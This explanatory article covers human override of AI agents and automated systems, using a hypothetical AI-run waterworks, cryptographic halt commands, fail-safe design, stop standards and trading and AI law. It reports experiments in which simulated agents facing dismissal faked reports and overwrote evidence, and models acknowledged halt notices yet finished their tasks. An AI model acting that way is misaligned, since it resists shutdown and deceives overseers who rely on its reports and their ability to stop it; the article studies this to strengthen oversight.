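# Human override of autonomous systems: direct sight of system state and signed halt commands

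## What a human override consists of

A human override lets a person take control away from a machine that acts on its own. Examples include emergency stops on factory machines, brake handles in railway carriages, and brokers' kill switches for trading programs. In the form described here, the person can see what the system is actually doing through a channel that bypasses the software in charge, and the receiving equipment can check where a halt command came from. Engineers in machine safety, process control, transport, finance and computer security have each developed parts of this combination, but no single standard defines it.

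Human override has become more urgent because companies now connect AI agents to systems that do real work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps with software tools. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) writes that the same fault that leads a chatbot to invent a fact and misinform its user may lead an agent to delete the wrong file.

*Automation* here means the software or AI that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person. The *operator* is the person responsible for watching the automation and authorized to halt it. A *halt* is a command or event that ends the automation's power to act and brings the system to its *safe state*, a condition in which it can be left without causing harm.

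### A hypothetical waterworks

In a hypothetical waterworks, an AI agent runs six pumps that lift water into a tank above a town. Each pump delivers 150 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws 300. With *n* pumps running, the volume in the tank therefore changes by 150*n* − 300 cubic metres an hour. The tank has a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres and contains 800, which leaves room for 200.

| Pumps running | Inflow per hour | Town's draw per hour | Change per hour | Result |
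|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 × 150 = 900 | 300 | +600 | 200 ÷ 600 = ⅓ hour: overflow in 20 minutes |
| 2 | 2 × 150 = 300 | 300 | 0 | the level holds |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | −300 | 800 ÷ 300 = 2⅔ hours: empty in 2 hours 40 minutes |

The *time to harm*, the time between the start of a fault and the first serious damage, is therefore 20 minutes if the fault starts all six pumps. A human override has to be completed within that time. For comparison, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's new emergency procedure for its own agents has responders pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the waterworks, a response that took the full 30 minutes would come ten minutes after the water had reached the street.

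Switching everything off is not obviously safe either, because it prevents the flood but eventually leaves the town without water. Running two pumps is better, but only while the town keeps drawing 300 an hour. A *missed halt*, a stop that was needed but did not happen, floods the street. A *false halt*, a stop that was not needed, does no damage at first but later leaves people without water.

### Why a stop button inside the automation is not enough

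Suppose the vendor has put a red stop button on the agent's own web page, next to the tank level, which the agent reads from a sensor and passes to the page. One night a software fault makes the agent read 800 as 500, and it starts all six pumps. The page shows a half-full tank, so the operator has no reason to press the button. If she does press it, perhaps because someone has phoned about water in the road, her click goes as a message to the same faulty program, which may have frozen or may finish other work before handling it.

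The same software runs the pumps, supplies the evidence the operator would use to decide whether to stop them, and transmits her order, so a single fault can cause all three to fail.

Evidence is the part of a human override that people most easily overlook. *Reported state* is what the automation, or a display it feeds, shows about the system; *raw state* is the measurements and records that reach the operator without passing through the automation. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies warn that AI can fabricate plausible but false data and mislead decision-makers. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. They add that when AI acts directly on the controls, problems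 can escalate before operators notice them. Among other measures, they recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

None of this requires an AI that works against its operators, though experiments have produced that too. Perez cites a test in which simulated financial agents, facing dismissal, faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data that would have exposed them. He also notes that the dilemmas in such studies are artificial, that the models often show signs of suspecting a test, and that nobody has measured how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The frequency matters less to the design of an override than one might think, because a sensor fault has the same effect on the display.

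Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether language models obey a halt that is only a request. Six models were given a task with tools, and a halt notice appeared in the tools' output partway through. The models stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. An earlier experiment with two OpenAI models put the notice directly into the conversation, where it was hard to miss. Both models acknowledged it in every one of 20 runs and finished the task anyway. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The variation between models is the more durable result, because it means an operator cannot assume that an untested agent will comply.

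Munirathinam then moved the stop out of the model and into the surrounding program, where a small routine looked for the notice and ended the run as soon as it appeared. This worked in all 120 runs. He points out that the design guaranteed this result, because the model never got another turn after the notice appeared.

Controls in the surrounding program can also let actions through. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined the approve, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries that run an agent's model and tools. Five of them can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only one branch of the work while a parallel branch carried on. At the waterworks, an agent might ask permission to open a valve and, in the same step, start a fifth pump. The pump would already be running by the time the operator refused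 the valve request. Khan also found actions that took effect after a cancellation or a reported timeout. When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs let actions through in this way. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models issued their changes one at a time and the gap did not appear, so many deployments may not encounter it. Khan's repair is a separate gate outside the framework, which works only if every action has to pass through it.

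Both results come from preprints, each by a single researcher, but they are consistent with a simpler argument from how agents work. Perez explains that a model's output does nothing until a program executes it. "Start pump five" is only text until other software, with the right passwords, passes the command to the motor. People can put a stop at that point, whatever text the model produces. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

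### The chain from raw state to safe state

A working override is a chain:

raw state → operator's decision → signed halt → enforcement point → safe state → reversal, where possible

At the waterworks, the raw state might come from a float in the tank and a current meter on each pump motor, with their own wires to a panel in the control room. The float shows the water level, and the meters show which pumps are drawing power, regardless of what the agent's log contains.

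The operator then has to decide whether to intervene. Equipment cannot make this decision, and failing to make it can be fatal. Perez recounts an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later.

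She presses a control to send a *signed halt*, a command whose cryptographic signature proves who issued it and that nobody altered it on the way. It goes to the *enforcement point*, the component outside the automation's reach that makes the halt take effect. Here that is a locked cabinet containing the switches that feed the pump motors and a small receiver that checks the command and opens the switches. The agent has no password for the cabinet and no connection that could change its settings. The *halt channel* is everything between her decision and the stop: the control, the keys, the link, the receiver and the switches.

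An AI service spread over many machines has no such cabinet or, as Axios puts it, no single plug to pull. Companies instead combine detection with several ways of cutting off what agents need, such as credentials and computing resources. The chain is the same except that it ends in several enforcement points, so a halt that reaches only some of them leaves part of the activity running.

*Reversal* means undoing or offsetting actions already taken. If the halt arrives 15 minutes after all six pumps started, the tank has gained 150 cubic metres and holds 950. With the pumps off, the town uses that surplus in half an hour, after which two pumps can hold the level at 800 again. If the halt had come at 25 minutes, about 50 cubic metres would already have overflowed, and since no command can reverse a spill, the utility could only clean up and pay for the damage.

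An override works only if every link up to the safe state works, so it is less reliable than any single link. If five links each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five work together only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Delays also add up. If there are 20 minutes in which to act, a level reading that arrives two minutes late and a telephone call that takes ten leave eight minutes for the decision and the stop.

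### Signatures, shared keys and what they prove

Attackers have a reason to target a channel that can cut off a town's water supply. An agent that obeys commands from anyone is no safer than one that ignores them all. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The receiver in the cabinet must therefore be able to tell the operator's command from an imitation.

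The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the simplest use. The sender computes the value, the receiver computes it again from the message that arrived, and if the two match, the receiver can assume that the message has not changed. This detects accidental changes, but a forger can write a new message and compute its value, so the check has to involve a secret.

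A *message authentication code* uses a secret key shared by sender and receiver. The sender combines the message with the key to produce a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and checks that the tags match. Some of these codes use a hash function. Another, CMAC (NIST, 2005), uses a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. The method is quick and suits small devices, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A thief who copies the key out of the cabinet can therefore issue commands, and an investigator cannot prove from the tag alone whether a command came from the operator or from somebody with access to the receiver.

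Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer creates a *digital signature* with a secret private key, and others verify it with a matching public key that anyone may know. The cabinet then needs only the operator's public key, so someone who breaks into it and reads that key still cannot sign anything. A third party can also check the signature later, which makes it hard for the signer to deny having given the order. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says that a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that the information did not change afterwards. According to the same page, the US government approved two further signature standards in August 2024 that are intended to withstand quantum computers, which threaten the current standards. This matters for plant equipment because it can stay in service for decades.

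A valid signature on a halt command proves only that someone used the private key, and that person could be a thief. According to NIST, the security of the whole scheme depends on keeping that key secret. The signature also doesn't prove that the command is new. In a *replay* attack, someone records a genuine halt command and sends the same bytes again days later, and the signature is still valid. The signature also doesn't show whether the decision to halt was wise.

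### Fail-safe design

A signed halt command has no effect if it never arrives, for example because a digger has cut the cable between the control room and the cabinet. *Fail-safe design* deals with this by making the equipment go to the safe state when something fails, without anyone having to act.

The usual example is the switch that feeds a motor. A small electric coil holds the switch closed against a spring. If the coil loses current, because the operator presses stop, a wire breaks or the control room loses power, the spring opens the switch and the motor stops. If the switch instead needed a pulse of current to open, the motor would keep running after a wire broke. Software can imitate the spring with a *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless it is renewed. For example, the agent's permission to run more than two pumps might last five minutes at a time. If the control room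 loses contact just as all six start, the tank gains at most 50 cubic metres before the permission expires.

This arrangement causes more false halts, since every broken wire now stops something. The spring also brings the pumps to rest, which is safe at this plant for only 2 hours 40 minutes. Machine-safety standards distinguish stops that cut the power at once from those that first bring the machine to a controlled rest. For plants that use AI, CISA and its partners recommend fail-safes that return the process to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds below which the plant stops relying on the AI. At this plant, a simple float controller, of the kind waterworks used long before AI, could take over and keep two pumps running.

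### Whose authority

Engineers can build all of this without settling its purpose. That purpose is sometimes described as human *sovereignty* over the system, which here means that final authority rests with people who answer for the consequences. The CISA guidance takes the same position when it holds humans ultimately responsible for functional safety. This position doesn't specify which humans have that authority. The night-shift operator has a claim to it, as do her manager, the vendor's engineer who can log in from another country, the water regulator and the people who live below the tank. They may disagree, for example when the vendor sees a harmless software fault and the people downhill see the tank overflowing.

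Perez divides the problem into who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging it. His example is the June 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic. The company was technically able to withdraw its models, but the two sides disagreed over who had the final say on their safety. Statutes and contracts settle some of these questions, but the public keys stored in the cabinet determine whose command will actually stop the pumps, regardless of the organisation chart.

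A person named on that chart may also have little control over the system. Legal scholars call someone who takes the blame for an automated system without controlling it a "liability sponge", a term Perez traces to Elish and Hwang. The operator whose red button is on the agent's own web page is close to that position.

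## Deciding what must be stoppable, how fast and into what state

Designers of an override start by listing the harmful actions the automation could take. For each action, they need a safe state to put the system into and an estimate of how long the action would take to cause harm. At the waterworks, where the tank holds 800 of a possible 1,000 cubic metres, the list might begin like this.

| Action by the agent | Harm | Time to harm | Safe state |
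|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all six pumps | Tank overflows into the street | 20 minutes | Float controller in charge, about two pumps running |
| Runs three pumps | Tank overflows into the street | 80 minutes | Float controller in charge, about two pumps running |
| Stops every pump | Town runs out of water | 2 hours 40 minutes | Float controller in charge, about two pumps running |
| Starts a pump that a mechanic has opened for repair | Mechanic is injured | Less than a second | That pump without power |

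The utility has to make it impossible for the pump to start, for example by locking its switch open before the mechanic begins work. An override can't protect him, because nobody can stop the pump before it hurts him.

The other times depend on how full the tank is. At 950 cubic metres, six pumps would fill the remaining 50 in five minutes. Designers therefore have to plan for the worst starting conditions they allow, or restrict those conditions. Perez points out that physics sets a train's braking time, but a speed limit or a minimum gap between trains can still leave enough time to stop. Similarly, the utility could wire the plant so that only three pumps can run at once. That would raise the shortest overflow time from 20 minutes to 80, but the tank would refill more slowly after a fire.

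### When a stopped system is still dangerous

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

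The train was already stopped, and cutting the power removed part of what held it in place. Perez recounts that the regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a halted train, rather than on when to halt one.

Designers therefore also have to ask what keeps a system in its safe state, and for how long. If the town's demand falls from 300 cubic metres an hour to 200 at night, two pumps add 100 an hour to the tank, which overflows after two hours. So the safe state in the table is a working float controller, which can switch pumps on and off as demand changes.

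### What the machine-safety rules require

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2015), sets requirements for emergency stops on machines. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without impairing protections such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

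The standard also requires designers to work out the consequences of a stop in advance, and to arrange it so that a person deciding whether to press the button doesn't have to consider them. An operator who hears that there is water in the road shouldn't have to remember that the town still needs a supply. Her one press should put the float controller in charge.

The ISO standard allows an emergency stop to trigger actions other than stopping, and each button covers a predetermined section of the machinery, called its span of control. The utility could therefore have the button cut power to pumps three to six and leave pumps one and two under the float controller. The standard also requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and notes that equipment such as braking devices may have to keep running, as the air supply at Nantes needed to.

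ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute for them, and excludes machines on which it would not reduce the risk. In a note, ISO adds that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, which is the danger a mechanic faces.

How the machine comes to rest is the subject of another standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines three stop categories, which the equipment maker Schneider Electric summarises in *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*:

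- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, the pump's spring-loaded switch opens immediately. This is simple and hard to defeat, but the sudden change in flow can send a pressure surge through a long pipe and crack it. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows over perhaps 30 seconds before the switch opens. In a category 2 stop, the pump stops but its motor drive stays powered, so one more command could start it again. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used for shutdown when there is danger, but category 2 may not.

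Category 1 has a weakness if the automation is suspected of misbehaving, because the stop relies on the drive to slow the motor during those 30 seconds, and an agent that can send commands to the drive might interfere. The cabinet therefore needs its own timer, which opens the switch after 30 seconds whether or not the motor has slowed.

### Four types of stop

Perez distinguishes four types of stop, each of which adds a difficulty. The simplest is stopping an escalator. The danger is visible and pressing the button usually makes people safer, though an abrupt stop can throw riders down the steps. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about a metre and a half), but an emergency stop acts at once.

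In a process plant such as a refinery, a sudden stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process controls heat, pressure and reacting chemicals. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the reaction may run out of control or toxic gas may escape. Engineers therefore decide the order of shutdown in advance and build a separate automatic system to carry it out.

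On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile along the line, unless he reached a signal box sooner. He clipped small explosive charges to the rail so that the bangs would warn the next driver. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

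That arrangement depends on someone answering. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

Perez's fourth type is agentic AI. The developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop only part of the system. Tasks the agent has already scheduled may still start, and the agent may try to get around the stop. Perez finds the plant and the railway difficult in different ways, and he doesn't strictly rank the types.

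The waterworks combines two of them. Its pumps and pipes need an orderly shutdown, as a process plant does. If the agent has also scheduled pump starts in a separate program, switching off the agent will not cancel them, so the list of harmful actions has to include anything the agent can arrange to happen later.

### The time budget

For an override to prevent the harm, four steps have to fit inside the time to harm:

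detection + decision + transmission + stopping < time to harm

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until the operator understands that something is wrong, and decision lasts from then until she acts. Transmission covers sending the halt and checking it at the receiver, and stopping lasts until the system reaches its safe state. The table shows these four stages for six pumps filling the tank, which starts at 800 cubic metres.

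| Step | Prompt detection | Slow detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Stopping | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Compared with 20 minutes to harm | 5 minutes to spare | 2 minutes too late |

The tank gains 10 cubic metres a minute, so being two minutes late puts about 20 cubic metres of water in the street. Faster transmission and stopping would not solve this, because in the slow case detection and decision alone take the full 20 minutes.

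If people misread an alarm, the detection step continues after it sounds. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

People can fail to decide to stop even when the danger is known and the rule is clear. Perez cites a flight-safety study which found that pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they were required to break off all of them. People can also become faster. After the fatal accident on the Massachusetts escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that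 the campaign made the difference, but they do show how widely the time for this step can vary. Designers should budget a pessimistic time for it, because the typical time will be too short when people respond slowly.

### When no person can be fast enough

If the human steps alone take longer than the time to harm, equipment has to act first. An *automatic trip* is a device that halts a system when a measurement crosses a preset limit. At the waterworks, a float switch at 900 cubic metres could switch control of the pumps from the agent to the float controller. With all six pumps running, the tank would rise from 800 to 900 cubic metres in ten minutes, so the trip would act before the operator's halt in either column of the table.

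The person's main task is then to decide whether to restart. She can look at the raw state, find out why the level rose and reset the trip when she is satisfied. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines, similarly allows automatic monitoring to stop a hazardous process, prevent its restart or raise an alarm.

Setting the trip limit at 810 cubic metres would cause false halts during ordinary refilling. At 990, there would be no margin, because six pumps would fill the remaining space in one minute, which is as long as they take to stop.

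Trading programs leave far less time. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

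A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. On that server, a setting meant for the new code switched on an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change to the software had stopped this routine from registering when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

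Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so employees had to know them already. When trading was heavy, the tool also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports.

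The SEC found several controls and procedures missing:

- Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those that had entered.
- It had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself misbehaved.
- It had not connected firm-wide capital limits to a control that would automatically block further orders.
- It had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident, and its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

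Without that guidance, the staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old routine there too and made the problem worse.

The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million. If the $6.65 billion in positions had accumulated evenly over 45 minutes, it would have grown by about $148 million a minute and passed that limit in less than a second. Only an automatic block could have acted in time. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

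A person could still have limited the damage by disconnecting the router. On the same assumption of even growth, doing so after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of the final position. Knight would have had to sell or buy back those shares, because stopping new orders doesn't undo completed trades. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

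### Graded responses or a single stop

A full stop is a disruptive response to a small fault. TechTarget, a trade publication, recommends that businesses running AI agents have several responses available, from slowing an agent to shutting it off. The table applies four of them to the waterworks eight minutes into the fault, when all six pumps are running, the tank holds 880 cubic metres and 12 minutes remain.

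| Response | What happens to the agent | What happens to the water |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | It may run no more than three pumps | Overflow is 48 minutes away instead of 12 |
| Pause | It sends no new commands, and the pumps stay as they are | The tank overflows in 12 minutes |
| Isolate | It loses its network connections and passwords | The tank overflows in 12 minutes unless other equipment changes the pumps |
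| Stop | It loses control of the pumps to the float controller | The overflow is averted |

Pausing an agent that answers customers is often harmless, because little happens while it waits. But when an agent that controls a pumping station is paused, the station keeps operating in whatever condition the agent left it. Each type of intervention therefore needs to be checked for the state it leaves the system in, and one that sounds mild, such as pausing, may be the most dangerous.

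Restriction gives people time to respond, and a mistaken restriction does little harm, so it can be triggered on weaker evidence than a full stop. This helps when an agent drifts from its task in small steps, none alarming in itself. Perez cites a preprint by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An automatic restriction could then hold the agent back while a person investigates.

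An operator choosing between four controls needs longer to decide, and she has to weigh the effects of each, which ISO's rule on emergency stops is meant to spare her. The two approaches can be combined if automatic monitors apply the milder measures and the operator has one control that always leads to the safe state. TechTarget's version also includes a manual button for a complete stop, which it treats as a last resort.

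TechTarget also recommends that a kill switch take effect within fractions of a second, because agents act at computer speed. Knight's router needed a stop that fast. At the waterworks, cutting the one-minute transmission to a fraction of a second would save less than a minute, while a better level alarm could save seven minutes.

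## Deciding who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Knight Capital's staff could disconnect the faulty router, but they had no clear guidance on when to do it. A utility with a fast and reliable halt channel has the same problem until it decides who may use that channel. It could give that right to anyone present, trained operators, the automation's supplier, or a public body such as a court or ministry.

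### Who can hold the right to stop

| Holder | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Escalator button | Somebody is often close to the danger | Needless stops, which are hard to trace to a person |
| Qualified operator | Refinery unit | Knows how to stop the process safely | May not be the person who sees the danger |
| Supplier | AI developer that withdraws a model | Can cut off every customer at once | Can't see local consequences, and may lose income by stopping |
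| Court or ministry | Grounding of an aircraft type | Can compel an unwilling company | Usually acts after harm has occurred |

Giving everyone the right to order a halt makes missed halts less likely but false halts more likely. If five people near a machine each have a 30% chance of noticing a danger and acting on it, and they decide independently, at least one of them acts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Similarly, if each of 20 employees has a 1% chance of stopping the plant needlessly in a given month, the chance of at least one false halt that month is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). In practice people influence one another, so five bystanders may offer little more protection than one.

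Perez reports that one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways have long threatened to fine people for misusing alarms, and a notice beside the handle in 1933 set the penalty at £5. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

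Letting anyone order a shutdown is too dangerous in a refinery, where a mishandled one can cause an explosion. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court recognised a much weaker right for other employees, who may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. That right protects workers who walk away, but it does not let them stop the plant.

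California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Under its refinery standard, in force since October 2017, employers must let any employee who notices a process safety hazard recommend a partial or complete shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows how to stop the process, may order one. The standard covers only petroleum refineries.

A recommendation takes time, however. If a mechanic at the waterworks sees water in the road and needs three minutes to reach the operator by telephone, those minutes come out of the 20 available. The utility could let anyone on site hand the pumps to the float controller, since a needless handover does little harm, and follow the refinery rule for the riskier step of cutting all power.

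Public bodies differ in their power to stop a plant. According to Perez, a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The US environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to 60 days where a lawsuit is impracticable. Under the EU's Seveso Directive, which covers major industrial hazards, member states must prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. All these powers can force an unwilling company to stop, but they are too slow to prevent a tank from overflowing in 20 minutes.

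### Why the right to halt is wider than the right to resume

The ISO rules on emergency stops make it easier to halt a machine than to restart it. A simple cost comparison helps explain why.

Let *p* be the probability that a fault is real, *H* the damage if nobody stops it, and *F* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

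If a flood would cost the town $200,000 and a false halt would cost $2,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1%. A passer-by with one piece of weak evidence, such as a wet road on a dry night, may have good reason to press the button. Restarting requires bringing the probability of a remaining fault back below 1%, usually by finding the cause, repairing it and testing the repair, which far fewer people can do.

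The threshold rises with the cost of stopping. If a false halt cost $100,000, the threshold would be one third, and a wet road would no longer be enough to justify stopping. A false halt costs more at a refinery than on an escalator, which is a reason to give fewer people the right to halt a refinery.

Railways applied a similar rule long before anyone wrote it as a formula. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required guards, engine-drivers, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry explosive warning charges. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

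The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, shows the same imbalance. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, before investigators had established a cause. The FAA set no end date for its order and lifted it about 20 months later, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

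A halt can last too long. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the suspension for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the department replaced it with a similar one. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The people who may order a halt therefore need to know beforehand what evidence is required to end it and who will judge that evidence. At the waterworks, a restart might require the agent's readings to match the float and the current meters for a full day, and either a named engineer or a deputy could approve it.

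### When an outsider can stop the system

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It provided Claude Mythos 5, a sister model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

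The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

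Access returned in stages. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. Access resumed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez thinks current rules on stopping AI include almost nothing about this kind of conditional reopening.

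The order named foreign nationals, but the only control Anthropic could apply in time cut off every customer, including those with no part in the dispute. If the waterworks' agent had run on Fable 5, the utility would have lost it on a Friday without any say, possibly with all six pumps running. A stop ordered by an outsider can therefore take control away from the operator as well as the automation, unless the plant goes to its safe state whenever it loses the agent.

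An outsider can also refuse to stop a system when the operator asks, or restart it after she has halted it. The utility can reduce these risks by separating the supplier's service from the plant. The supplier could withdraw its model, and the float controller would then take over. But the supplier would have no key to the cabinet and could not cancel the operator's halt. If the utility wants several people to share control of a command, it can require more than one signature.

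### What existing law requires

Trading law contains some of the most detailed duties. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which governs algorithmic trading by investment firms, requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which program and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does, so the decision doesn't rest only with traders who profit from continuing to trade. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

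Cancelling unexecuted orders does nothing about completed trades, which were Knight's main problem. Article 15 partly addresses this gap with an automatic limit. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off without waiting for anyone's order, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that customers can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule relies on automatic blocking, which suits the speed of these markets, and doesn't mention a kill switch.

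The EU AI Act is broader and less exact. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used as safety components in the water supply. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so what each system needs is open to dispute.

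Under Article 26(5), the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the public authority responsible, without undue delay. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence a suspension requires or when operation may resume. Article 26(2) partly answers the first point by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act lets each deployer choose those people.

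Neither article applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A European waterworks whose agent counted as a safety component would therefore have until December 2027 to obtain a stop from its supplier. It would also need a way to run the pumps while the agent was suspended.

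The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A system that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end the engagement or ask for further human input before continuing. Trained operators must have information about the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

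The directive defines one class of weapon, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, by the operator's ability to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This amounts to a time-to-harm test, but the directive sets no figure in seconds. It also doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Because the directive is departmental policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

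### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

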